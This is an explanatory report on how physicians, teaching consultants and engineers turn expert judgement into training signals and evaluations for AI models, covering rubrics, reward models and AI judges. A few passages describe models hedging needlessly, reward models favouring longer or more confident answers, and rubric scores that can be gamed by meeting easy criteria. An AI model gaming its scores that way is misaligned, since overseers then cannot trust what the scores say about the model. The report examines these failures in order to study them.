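# Roles of domain experts and machine learning engineers in human feedback for AI

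## Who supplies human feedback to an AI model, and at which steps?

Human feedback, in AI development, means people's judgements of a model's outputs, which a developer uses to train or test the model. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that this objective differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Developers therefore usually use human feedback to train chatbots to follow instructions in this way.

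A rater is a person who judges a model's outputs to provide feedback. Some raters are domain experts, who know the field in which others will use the output through training or practice, such as a paediatrician for questions about fevers or a teacher for lesson plans. Others are crowd workers, recruited through an online platform that doesn't require such knowledge. In this report, "engineer" means a machine learning engineer, one of the technical staff who build, train or test the model. Language models called AI judges now do a growing share of the judging, scoring another model's outputs in place of a human rater.

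A chatbot that answers medical questions shows how domain experts and machine learning engineers divide the work. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, and that the company works with over 260 physicians across 60 countries. A parent might ask, for example, whether a child with a cough and a fever needs to see a doctor.

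### Standards, prompts and model answers

Physicians can help define a good answer to a medical question because they know which omissions are dangerous. OpenAI's physicians review sample replies, describe the ideal behaviour and name the ways a reply can fail. Their comments become rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that a person or an AI judge uses to score an answer. In a rubric for a parent's question about a sick child, one item might award points for asking the child's age, and another might deduct points for failing to say that trouble breathing needs urgent care.

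Engineers with no medical knowledge may still decide a good deal at this stage, because someone must turn the standard into instructions that many raters can follow. In a project at OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues wrote those instructions and answered raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. They acknowledged that the model was therefore learning their own preferences as well as the raters'. A developer may also set a general standard that applies across fields. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes training the model toward the values in a document that the company calls a constitution.

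An AI can write the rubrics too. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), a method for training medical models, prompts a language model to act as the lead physician on a teaching hospital's review board. The model then writes criteria worth anything from minus ten points, for a potentially life-threatening error, to plus ten, for a potentially life-saving action. But a model in that role may not judge as a physician would. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which presents over 40,000 human comparisons released by the chip company NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote that they knew of no evidence on how well role-playing models give preference feedback compared with human specialists.

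The model also needs prompts to practise on. In *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, a 2026 CNN report, Gold describes how Alice Chiao, an emergency physician, draws prompts from cases in her decades of practice. She writes some as a worried patient would and others in the jargon of an intake form. An engineer would be unlikely to think of the second kind. Engineers can, however, control the mix of prompts. Ouyang and colleagues took most of theirs from customers, removed near-duplicates, limited each user to 200 and filtered out personal information. Language models now write many prompts as well, starting from a few human examples. Even so, Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, names prompts and very hard tasks as the main things developers still want from people, apart from comparisons of answers.

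For some prompts, a person then writes an example answer, and engineers train the chatbot to imitate it. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors did this at the start of their project, whose first training set held about 13,000 prompts. Chiao does something similar when she rewrites a reply that strikes her as misleading, alarmist or unsafe. But AI has replaced people more thoroughly at this step than at any other. In *Lecture 7* of his course on the subject, Lambert judges that answers from a stronger model are now better than those of most human writers at scale.

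OpenAI's own comparison suggests the same for medicine. The company asked physicians to answer representative health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians then compared their answers with those of several models. The panel rated the answers of GPT-5.5 Instant, a model from May 2026, above the physicians' and found fewer failures in them, such as missed warning signs. If that holds for health questions in general, physicians' time is probably better spent judging answers than writing them.

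### Comparing outputs and training on the comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on the fact that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. The chatbot produces two replies to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. The introductory text *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recommends comparing replies in pairs because raters give inconsistent marks when they score them one at a time.

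A chatbot produces too many replies in training for people to compare them all. Engineers therefore use the comparisons that people did make to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply raters would prefer. The chatbot then answers prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and the training program adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another introductory text, adds that engineers usually include a penalty to keep the chatbot close to its starting version.

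Ouyang and colleagues show how a limited amount of human judgement can guide further training. Raters ranked outputs for some 33,000 prompts, and a reward model trained on those rankings then supplied the scores for the last stage of training, which used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Raters preferred the resulting model's outputs to those of GPT-3, an earlier model more than a hundred times its size.

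A model learns raters' habits as well as their knowledge. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to reward humility about what one can know, and later noticed that their model hedged on simple questions with fairly clear answers. They suspected that the reward model had learned the raters' preference for hedging. If so, the engineers' instruction influenced the raters' judgments, which then changed the chatbot's behavior in a way no one had intended.

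The people who make the comparisons vary a great deal. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, mostly through Upwork and Scale AI, and generally told them to skip items that required expertise they lacked. This rule is sensible, but it leaves the hard medical questions without feedback. Wang and colleagues recruited more than 6,400 raters and required those who judged science and mathematics answers to have a relevant degree. Three to five people judged each pair of answers, and they could search the web but not use AI tools.

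Anthropic uses crowd workers to select preferred answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke the model into misbehaving. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people produced those chats on the company's human feedback platforms in about eleven months. Ordinary users also contribute when they press a thumbs-up button or choose between two replies.

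AI judges now make many of these comparisons. They are quick and cheap, but a chatbot that learns from them may inherit their biases. Lambert reports that the leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that outsiders don't know how they balance human and AI judgements. Developers can also train on rubric scores instead of comparisons, with an AI judge marking each answer. This suits tasks that have no single checkable answer. At Mercor, the company that engages Chiao, experts consult others in their field to write a rubric, then grade the answers against it themselves. The grades go back into training.

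Engineers run this whole stage, and much of their work is logistics. Lambert describes a typical contract in which a data supplier delivers batches weekly for six weeks, and the team uses the early ones mainly to correct its instructions. If the training software is not ready when the data arrive, the data go out of date, because the answers that people compare should come from the current model or a closely related one. Experts also have to give feedback more than once, because a new version of the chatbot makes new mistakes that someone has to judge.

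### Testing the model and watching it in use

Before release, the developer has to test how well the chatbot works. Physicians can write the test cases and rubrics, and they can try to make the model give harmful or wrong answers, which is called red teaming. According to TechTarget, physician advisors tested 6,924 conversations before OpenAI released ChatGPT for Clinicians. Engineers build the test, run it on each version of the model, and keep its questions out of the training data.

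AI judges increasingly do the marking. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, experts write 30 yes-or-no criteria for each case, and a language model applies them once they are final. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) measured how well such a judge can replace a physician. They collected 9,217 scores that physicians had given to answers on clinical cases, then gave several language models the same answers and the published rubrics.

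On three of the five tasks, the best commercial model agreed with physicians at least as often as physicians agreed with one another. It agreed less often on the other two, most clearly on patient management decisions, where its agreement was 84% compared with 95% among physicians. No model was reliable throughout. On one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the physicians' scores 68% of the time and GPT-5 only 30%.

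A small amount of expert work fixed much of this. Buckley and colleagues trained a smaller model on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task, and its agreement with physicians rose on all five tasks. On difficult published hospital cases, agreement rose from 82% to 92%, level with the physicians themselves.

Buckley and colleagues then used this AI judge for an experiment too large for human graders. They fed GPT-5 each case a few words at a time. On all four cases in the diagnostic set, GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the available marks from roughly the first 40 words. They suspect that some rubrics reward good guesses over clinical reasoning. An AI judge can apply a bad rubric exactly as written thousands of times, and it takes someone who knows the field to spot the problem.

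After a model is released, physicians cannot keep up with the volume of replies. OpenAI's physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 sample replies to date, while ChatGPT handles billions of health messages a week. Automated monitors check the live traffic instead, and the company reports that the share of health replies with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. That figure can only cover the kinds of error that the monitors detect. Engineers can build and adjust the monitors, but a physician would have to read some of the unflagged replies to learn what the monitors miss.

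### Judging in training and checking in use

Discussions of experts and AI often confuse two questions: who can best judge an output during training, and who should check an output before somebody acts on it. The term human-in-the-loop covers both, since it refers to any design in which a person supplies or checks some of a system's judgements.

A physician who rates replies for training works on a sample of them, with no patient waiting. Colleagues may rate the same reply, and engineers can discard a rating that differs too much from the others, as Wang and colleagues did. The rating slightly changes the replies that later parents get, but it does not help the parent who asked the question. A clinician who checks a reply in use is considering one patient and has perhaps a few minutes, and any error the clinician misses may reach that patient. The clinician may also know things that nobody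 typed into the chatbot. Chiao told Gold that a doctor sitting with a patient can see something beyond the history and the lab values.

The person who checks a model's output also varies by product, even when the same people gave the training feedback. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes OpenAI's consumer service as a support for medical care that is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. A parent who uses it reads the reply directly and is therefore the first person who can check it. OpenAI does not train its foundation models on these conversations, so a mistake the parent notices there does not become training data. With ChatGPT for Healthcare, which OpenAI sells for clinical work, the person reading the reply is usually a clinician. The same network of physicians gave feedback on the models for both products, so a hospital can infer little from physicians' involvement in training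 about who should read the output on the ward.

In software, more than in other fields, the domain expert and the engineer are likely to be the same person. The people who build language models are programmers, so they are qualified to judge a model's code but not, for example, its medical advice. Developers still hire outside programmers for this work. Wang and colleagues required raters who compared code to have software engineering experience, and asked them to consider comments and coding style along with the usual criteria. Mercor's chief executive told Gold that software engineers are the experts his company hires most. The overlap continues once the model is in use, because the programmer who asked for the code usually reads it, runs it and decides whether to keep it.

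## What do domain experts and engineers each decide in practice?

In most published machine learning projects, domain experts supply or check material, and someone else decides what the model is for. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 papers to find out who the experts were, when they took part and what they did.

### What published projects report

Díaz and Smith searched dblp, a bibliography of more than six million computer science publications, for titles with phrases such as "domain expert" or "human expert". They dropped phrases such as "gold standard" and "expert system" because papers with those phrases in their titles rarely mentioned an actual person. They also left out books, theses, reviews and position papers. They divided the remaining papers between them, but both read a tenth of the papers to check that they were classifying them the same way.

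In 51 of the 112 papers, the authors never explicitly defined the experts or non-experts they worked with. Díaz and Smith could sometimes infer a definition from other details, as with a 2003 paper whose "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate who tried out a system. For 29 papers they couldn't infer one, so a reader can't tell whether "expert" labels came from a consultant with twenty years of hospital experience or from someone who had taken a course.

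Authors who did define their experts mostly relied on degrees, certificates or job titles. These criteria can exclude people who know the subject best. Díaz and Smith describe a project in which social work students and community members both labelled tweets that might predict offline violence. The community members caught details about gang interactions that the students missed, even though community members had trained the students.

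Experts rarely had a say in the aim of a project. Díaz and Smith counted 44 instances in which experts helped collect data, usually by labelling it, and 4 in which they helped formulate the problem, which means deciding what the algorithm should predict and how people should use it. When they sorted the experts by role, they counted 84 instances in which an expert provided data or answered questions about how a process works, and 22 in which an expert advised on the problem more broadly or helped design the system. Most papers involved experts in only one phase, and 18 involved them in more.

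These numbers have limits, several of which Díaz and Smith acknowledge. They searched only titles, and only in English, so they missed every paper that discusses its experts only in the text. That probably makes the figure of 51 more striking, since an author who puts "expert" in the title has more reason than most to define it. The counts of roles are harder to interpret because they include only what authors wrote down. They would omit, for example, a radiologist who informally talked the engineers out of a bad idea. Díaz and Smith's example papers also date from 1997 to 2021, before developers commonly trained chatbots on human feedback.

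### The charge of deskilling

For *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022) interviewed 68 developers building AI for low-resource settings, where the domain experts include farmers and radiologists. The developers treated these experts as data collectors and gave them standard tasks to repeat. When the data was poor, the developers blamed the experts, calling them corrupt, lazy or non-compliant, and tried to improve the data by disciplining them.

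Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan call this deskilling. The developers need the experts for their skill but assign them work that uses very little of it. A farmer who could explain why a crop fails in one field and not the next may spend the day photographing leaves. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan want developers to treat domain experts as full technical colleagues who help create both the datasets and the models.

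Interviews with developers are good evidence of how developers see experts, especially when their answers reflect so badly on them, but they are weaker evidence of what the experts lost. The setting also matters, because a field worker in a poor district has less power to object than a physician paid to advise a large laboratory. Díaz and Smith make a similar point about their own papers, where most of the experts worked in professions with fairly good pay and status.

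Labelling can waste a professional's knowledge even when everyone is respectful. In one project that Díaz and Smith describe, researchers asked clinicians to make decisions about simulated sepsis cases from experience instead of from guidelines. The researchers clearly wanted knowledge that the textbooks lacked. But a label records only the clinician's decision, so an engineer who sees a thousand labels may still not know what the clinicians noticed in each case.

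### A teaching chatbot, from recordings to ratings

If contempt were the main cause of this pattern, a team that respected its experts should avoid it. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) studies such a team. Szymanski joined it for twelve weeks at a private US university in the summer of 2025 and recorded about 71 hours of observation. The team's three developers (a project manager with a background in user experience, a technical lead and a software engineer) were building InstructAI, a chatbot to advise university instructors on classroom problems.

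The domain experts were consultants at the university's teaching centre, who give instructors this kind of advice in person. A scholar from the centre set the project's vision and coordinated its requirements. An expert therefore helped formulate the problem, unlike in nearly all the work Díaz and Smith reviewed.

The developers first wanted to record the real consultations that took place at the centre every day, both to train the chatbot and to use as a standard for testing it. But recording might have discouraged instructors or changed what they said, and it could have damaged the trust the service depends on. It would also have meant extra work for the centre, such as obtaining consent, with no direct benefit. The project manager decided not to insist on recording.

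AI developers often need the knowledge of experts they have no authority over. *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority* (2024) compares two such projects, drawing on four years of fieldwork at a large fashion company. These experts can at least decide whether to take part. At the teaching centre, the objections to recording determined what data the chatbot could learn from, though no consultant worked on the model.

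As a substitute, the team recorded staged consultations with four participants. The transcripts were full of fillers and short replies that someone would have had to edit out, and people don't talk to a consultant the way they type to a chatbot. The developers then built a simulator in which a language model played an instructor with a problem and the experts typed advice. Eighteen experts took part in their own time, for hourly pay, and produced more than 130 dialogues.

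This worked better, but it was tiring. One expert could get through only two or three conversations in a 15-to-20-minute sitting because the simulated instructors kept bringing up similar problems. The expert began picking out the more interesting ones. If others did the same, the dialogues may over-represent unusual problems. The developers had checked the simulator beforehand with an AI judge, which rated its questions from good to excellent on criteria written by a team member. These ratings evidently did not show how repetitive the questions would feel to a consultant.

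The experts' dialogues were useful for testing, but too few and too alike for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of examples). So the team generated 1,000 synthetic dialogues in the same style, roughly seven for each one written by an expert. The team didn't have time to evaluate the synthetic dialogues directly, so it evaluated only the output of the chatbot trained on them. If the synthetic dialogues had reproduced the consultants' tone but not their reasons for asking a question, the chatbot would have learned only the tone.

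The developers asked for more help with the criteria for judging the chatbot. They had written a draft based on advice they found online, but thought it was generic. The project manager guessed that an AI judge using the draft would reach about six out of ten, and that expert input could raise this to nine. The team held three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts. The experts edited the draft, compared the AI judge's scores with their own opinions, and tried the chatbot.

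The experts made the criteria more descriptive and clarified the wording where they thought the judge's scores were wrong. But they could not see how changing a criterion affected the score, so they mostly made small edits to what the developers had written. Several also struggled to keep the task in mind. One needed a while to grasp that the AI was evaluating the chatbot while the experts were evaluating the criteria. Another wanted to see the criteria beforehand, to have time to connect them with real consulting work.

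At first, experts also rated the chatbot's answers. For each answer, they had to read the whole conversation, decide which criteria applied, give a score and justify it. They found this so tedious that the developers took over, reasoning that the workshops had taught them how an expert would judge. They also rewrote the AI judge's instructions until its rankings came closer to the experts' and their own. Even then, the technical lead found that adding to the prompt could change the scores.

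The developers also decided which rating criteria mattered, a decision that is only partly technical. They were comparing InstructAI with a standard GPT model, and if nearly every answer scored perfectly on a criterion, they treated it as less important and tried another. This is a sensible way to tell two models apart but a poor way to decide what makes advice good, because consultants may care most about a criterion that both models always meet.

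Szymanski and colleagues do not report how closely the developers' ratings matched the experts', so it is unknown how much accuracy was lost in the handover. Experts could have supplied a figure by spending a few hours re-rating a sample of the same conversations. Their loss of influence is clearer, because by the end their knowledge reached the chatbot mainly through imitations of their dialogues and through criteria that the developers and an AI judge applied. The developers did not intend to sideline the experts, but they had too little time at each step, and the experts' part was the slowest.

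### Consent and ownership

The consultants had joined for reasons including curiosity about AI, pay and trust in their university. One wanted to be able to recommend the tool to instructors and say they personally knew the people who made it. Several would have felt less comfortable giving the same help to a company.

Some experts worried about where their knowledge would go. One, who joked about the simulator taking the job, said, "I'm giving it all my tips and tricks". Most of the experts doubted that a chatbot could replace them, since instructors often come to them feeling vulnerable and need someone who will keep a confidence. Control over their advice was a harder issue, because a consultant can see how a colleague uses it, whereas the simulator passed it into a dataset that others could copy and reuse.

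Szymanski and colleagues found that the team used the data only in approved ways. But they warn that an expert who doesn't understand the technology may contribute knowledge without fully agreeing to how a team uses it. For instance, an expert who agreed to chat with a simulator may not have expected a team to generate a thousand imitations of those chats. They therefore want consent forms to specify whether contributions will be used for training, testing or deployment. They also suggest licence-like agreements that might restrict the material to research or to one organisation, and regular reviews in which experts check synthetic examples.

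Szymanski and colleagues propose going beyond an hourly rate and offering experts authorship, acknowledgement or shared rights in the resulting system. Shared rights would be hard to administer because, as they point out, expertise becomes difficult to trace once it is inside a model, so nobody could easily work out how much each expert contributed to a good answer. Limits on use that both sides agree on beforehand seem more workable because they don't depend on tracing.

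Copyright may not help much either. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) argues that translators met this problem before most professions, and that it is now reaching physicians' diagnoses, lawyers' contract reviews and teachers' corrections. Copyright and contracts treat each piece of work as a separate product, while a model learns the pattern of judgement across all of them. On that argument, a consultant could own every sentence typed into the simulator and still have no claim on the way of advising that the model learns from them.

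### Scarce time and unfamiliar controls

Engineers can answer the charge of deskilling by arguing that experts are expensive, have other work, and often don't know which parts of a model can be changed. If that is true, it is reasonable to ask experts for the judgements that only they can make and leave the rest to the technical staff.

The teaching chatbot supports the part about time. *Results-Actionability Gap* also supports it. For that paper, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on language models for fields such as health care, law and education. Three mentioned the expense of recruiting specialists, but 15 described an evaluation process that kept experts involved as the product developed. Some teams went back to the same people repeatedly to find out whether the product was improving. One participant explained that in legal research,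 an answer can go wrong in very specific ways, and a thumbs-down doesn't show which.

The interviews give less support to the claim about controls, because engineers often didn't know what to change either. Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. One team learned from a tester that its chatbot sounded patronising, but the complaint didn't show whether the cause was the tone of the instructions, the persona, the length of the replies or the order of the conversation. Another participant described having many things to adjust and no idea which to choose. Most of these teams were building on models that other companies had trained, and a laboratory that trains its own has more options. But if engineers can't trace the fault either, not knowing how the system works is a weak reason to exclude experts, who can still explain what is wrong with an answer and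 how much harm it could do.

Sometimes nobody decides. One participant recalled a meeting at which designers, product managers and engineers found they meant different things by quality. They settled on "groundedness", whether an answer is based on the customer's documents, because colleagues objected to it least. Nobody answered when the participant later asked whether they would withdraw the product over a bad score.

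Experts can also learn what is possible by trying things. In *PolicyPad*, Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025) observed 19 online workshops between January and April 2024, in which nine mental health clinicians helped OpenAI draft rules for its models. OpenAI or one of its collaborators set the agenda for each workshop. The clinicians sorted examples of users' messages into categories, then proposed rules and voted on them. Realistic examples brought out knowledge that an engineer would probably lack. When a user hinted at dark thoughts, one clinician wanted the model to ask how severe they were and how long they had lasted. Another suggested asking what the person could afford before recommending a therapist.

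But the clinicians had no model that followed their draft rules. One pointed out that a rule that sounds good may have unexpected consequences, and wanted to see the rules in action. The clinicians also spent a lot of time on wording, which the organisers thought a language model could tidy up later.

Feng and colleagues then built PolicyPad, a shared editor in which experts write rules and immediately see how a model behaves under them. They tested it with 22 experts in mental health and law, five of whom had attended the earlier workshops. The experts worked in small groups, once with PolicyPad and once with a simpler editor that also let them try their rules on a model. With either tool, they could spot unwanted behavior in the model, such as judging whether a risk was worth taking, then write a rule against it and check the result. Whether experts know what they can change therefore depends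 partly on the tools engineers give them.

PolicyPad's extra features, mainly example conversations and reminders of what makes a good rule, seemed to help experts come up with more new ideas. About 52% of the rules they wrote with it were new compared with published policies, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, against 18% with the simpler editor. But when groups rated each other's policies, they found the rules written with either tool about equally important and agreed with them about equally. Members of the research team made the final decisions about which rules were new, after a language model had screened them, and they often disagreed at first.

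Some lawyers raised a problem that the researchers had not planned for. The starting instructions told the groups to draw on real professional practice, but these lawyers objected that their rules of professional conduct do not bind an AI. One added that if those rules did apply, the model could not even begin to suggest answers. This disagreement is about what the product should be, and it would be hard to discover by asking lawyers to label replies.

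### How OpenAI divided the work on mental health

OpenAI has continued to work with clinicians since those workshops. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes the five steps it followed, with clinicians' help, to change how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. The company defines the problem, begins to measure it, reviews its definitions and policies with outside experts, changes the model and the product, and then measures again. By this account, clinicians become involved after the company has a definition for them to review. For example, OpenAI chose to begin with psychosis and mania, and the clinicians it consulted approved the choice. The order may be less strict in practice, since clinicians were already sorting users' messages into categories in the 2024 workshops.

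More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners from OpenAI's wider network of clinicians took part. Some wrote ideal replies to mental health prompts. Others analysed the model's replies, rated their safety, or gave general advice. OpenAI kept detailed guides to what makes a reply good or bad in a sensitive conversation, and its own staff trained the model. These clinicians kept the job of rating for longer than the consultants at the teaching centre did. It probably helped that OpenAI could spread the work over many more people.

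Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to compare the new version of GPT-5 with an older model, GPT-4o. They found that the new version gave 39% fewer undesirable replies in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, 42% fewer where users seemed emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and 52% fewer in conversations about self-harm and suicide. The clinicians still considered many of its replies undesirable, although OpenAI had deliberately picked hard cases.

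AI judges do the routine scoring. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which gives the safety results for the same update, language models check whether each reply contains anything the company's policy disallows. On the new mental health test, the share of replies that passed rose from 27% to 93%. This result isn't comparable with the clinicians' 39%, because the AI judges compared the update with the previous version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o.

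An AI judge applying OpenAI's policy can show that the model now does what the company wants. OpenAI's headline claim that unsatisfactory replies fell by 65% to 80% is the same kind of evidence, since the company estimated the drop against its own guides. The clinicians' reviews cover far fewer conversations, but they are better evidence that people in distress are getting better replies, because an AI judge will apply a guide or rubric even if it is bad.

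The clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, and some of that agreement would happen by chance because there were only two possible answers. OpenAI uses the disagreements to learn where professional opinion differs. But it still has to train a model that gives one reply, so in those cases the company must choose which clinicians to follow or find a reply that both sides would accept.

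## How is an expert's judgement turned into a training signal?

A training program needs a score for every reply, but physicians don't think in scores. Someone has to turn a judgement like "I wouldn't say that to this parent" into a scoring method that a computer can apply to thousands of replies no physician will read. The first step is elicitation, which means drawing out what an expert knows in a form that other people or a machine can use. AI developers were struggling with elicitation decades before chatbots.

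### Knowledge engineers and what experts can't explain

In the 1970s and 1980s, developers tried to capture expertise in expert systems, programs that reasoned from specialists' rules. The early system MYCIN, for example, used doctors' knowledge to diagnose infections. Knowledge engineers collected the rules. *Panel on Knowledge Engineering* (1989) describes their job as the art of applying AI research to difficult problems that need experts' knowledge. Much of the job was interviewing. A knowledge engineer might ask a doctor how to recognise a disease, write the answer as if-then rules, run the program on some cases and return to the doctor with its mistakes.

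Experts often can't answer such questions well, even when they want to help. *Eliciting Expertise* explains that much of their skill consists of rules of thumb from years of experience, and that it can become so routine that they no longer know what they do or why. Knowledge that people can use but can't easily put into words is called tacit knowledge. A paediatrician may see within seconds that a child is seriously ill, then explain her judgement with a textbook list that leaves out what she noticed. A program built from that list would miss it too.

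The anthropologist Diana Forsythe, who did long field research among builders of expert systems, criticised them for treating knowledge as a thing to extract from an expert. In *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993), she discussed why their systems tended to "fall off the knowledge cliff", the builders' phrase for failing on cases beyond what the program had stored. Forsythe thought that the builders' unstated assumptions contributed to what they saw as a technical problem, because they studied experts' work selectively and so gave the program an incomplete picture of it. *Knowledge acquisition for expert systems* (Forsythe and Buchanan, 1989) had already described pitfalls in how engineers interviewed experts and thought about the task.

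*Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, an essay Roy wrote for a course at MIT, summarises two of Forsythe's complaints, that engineers ignored tacit knowledge and that they treated one expert as representative of a whole field. Roy partly defends the engineers, arguing that any format for storing knowledge commits its user to a view of what exists and how to reason about it, so the format will bias the result however good the interview is. The same is true of chatbots, since a developer who asks a physician to choose between two replies has already decided to record the physician's knowledge as a choice.

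### Demonstrations, comparisons and critiques

Experts can write example answers, which engineers call demonstrations. These can pass on tacit knowledge, because a chatbot can pick up a physician's habit of asking about breathing before temperature without her explaining the reason. But nothing in the answer marks which features matter, so the chatbot will learn her stock phrases along with her medical judgement. It also learns nothing about which other answers would have been acceptable or dangerous. Demonstrations take the most expert time, since the expert has to research, plan and write each one. They may not be better than a model's answers, as OpenAI found when physicians compared the two on health questions.

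Choosing between two replies is much less work, and it also lets experts use knowledge that they can't explain. To turn choices into scores, engineers usually rely on a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives reply A the score r_A and reply B the score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

Suppose reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 1. The difference is 1 and exp(-1) is about 0.37, so the reward model predicts that a rater will choose A with probability 1/1.37, or about 0.73. If a physician does choose A, the training program moves the two scores slightly further apart. If she chooses B, it moves them closer together, by nearly three times as much, because the model gave that choice a lower probability. The prediction depends only on the difference, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result. A score therefore shows how a reply compares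 with others, but not whether it is safe to send.

A comparison records which answer the expert chose but not why, so if longer answers usually win, the reward model may learn to prefer length. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Two Bradley-Terry reward models picked the better answer 47% of the time, slightly below chance. They would do better on ordinary pairs, but the result suggests that they had learned to give a good deal of weight to appearance.

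Written critiques preserve some of the reasons behind an expert's judgement. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) gave 411 finance professionals sets of three AI-written briefings about companies. The professionals chose the best for content, for format and overall, then wrote what they liked about their favourite and what would improve it, a task meant to take under five minutes per set. A language model then revised the top-ranked briefings in two ways, either using the comments or guessing what was wrong from the votes alone.

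Another 100 professionals, who didn't know which version was which, rated both revisions above the originals and about equal to each other. The comments led to more improvements that drew on financial knowledge, while the votes worked better for finding irrelevant material to cut. A model can evidently guess many of an expert's objections, though less reliably when they are specialised. Critiques also need more processing than votes, because someone must turn them into better answers or general criteria before a training program can use them. Ling and colleagues used their critiques to build test material, not to train a model.

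### How a rubric becomes a score

Rubrics originated in education, as Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of their use with language models. Because a rubric states the expert's standard, it can be used to score answers the expert never sees. But the expert has to put that standard into words, which is a long-standing problem in knowledge engineering.

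The usual score is the sum of the weights of the criteria that an answer meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, explain that the division makes scores comparable between rubrics. For an answer to the parent whose child has a cough and a fever, a physician might write:

- says that trouble breathing needs urgent care (5)
- asks the child's age (3)
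- explains how to keep the child comfortable (2)
- recommends aspirin, which can cause a rare but dangerous illness in children (-4)

Suppose reply A gives the warning about breathing and the advice on comfort but recommends aspirin. It scores (5 + 2 - 4)/10 = 0.3. Reply B asks the child's age and gives the advice on comfort, with no warning and no aspirin, so it scores (3 + 2)/10 = 0.5. Training on these scores makes replies like B more likely.

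Suppose another physician thinks the warning matters more and raises its weight from 5 to 8. The positive weights now add up to 13, so reply A scores 6/13, or 0.46, and reply B scores 5/13, or 0.38. This change makes the training program favour the reply that recommends aspirin, which the physician surely didn't intend. Experts need to see how weights affect the scores when they set them. The consultants at the teaching centre edited criteria without seeing the effect on the score, so they could not have caught this problem.

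The formula lets good advice make up for bad. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness, because a model can miss a critical criterion and recover the lost marks by meeting easier ones. One remedy is to group criteria so that an answer earns the marks only if it meets every criterion in the group. The physician could also override the sum, for example by giving zero to any reply that recommends aspirin.

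Engineers usually choose the formula, and this choice can matter too. A reply that only recommends aspirin would score -0.4. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes open-source grading software that raises negative scores to zero. A reply that recommends aspirin but also gives the advice on comfort would go from -0.2 to zero as well, so training would not favour it over the first. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) sets out a formula that gives marks for avoiding an error. With the original weights, a blank reply would then score 4/14, or 0.29, for not mentioning aspirin.

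### Rubrics as Rewards

Experts can't easily write a separate rubric for each of tens of thousands of practice questions. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write the rubrics. They collected about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions, with reference answers that stood in for an expert's guidance. For each question, a model read the reference answer and wrote a rubric, with seven or eight criteria on average. It labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers weighted these labels 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They worded pitfalls so that an answer earned the marks by avoiding the error.

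The researchers then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. It wrote 16 answers to each question, and an AI judge scored them. In one version, the judge checked each criterion separately and a formula added up the weights. In another, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score out of ten. For comparison, they trained models on scores from a judge with no rubric.

The single mark based on a rubric worked best. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, it raised the score by up to 7% relative to training with marks from a judge that saw only the question and answer. Multiple-choice answers are either right or wrong, so the model could not have achieved this gain merely by learning what the judge marks highly. The advantage over a judge that had the reference answer but no rubric was smaller, though consistent, so much of the benefit may have come from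 the reference answers. Using the same general criteria for every question worked less well because they missed what each question required.

One of the published rubrics shows how much depends on the reference answer. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man whose blood is dangerously acidic. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too quickly could harm him. The rubric gives five points for using the formula and five for recommending the lower dose, so it rewards the caution that a doctor would probably most want the model to learn.

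A chemistry question asks, among other things, how "immulcifiers" (apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers") affect solubility. The reference answer says in one sentence that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene, so the model writing the rubric had to find most of its criteria elsewhere. It copied the misspelt word into a criterion worth four points. No chemist had to approve the rubric, though one would probably have corrected the error in seconds.

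### Rubrics by experts, by models and by both

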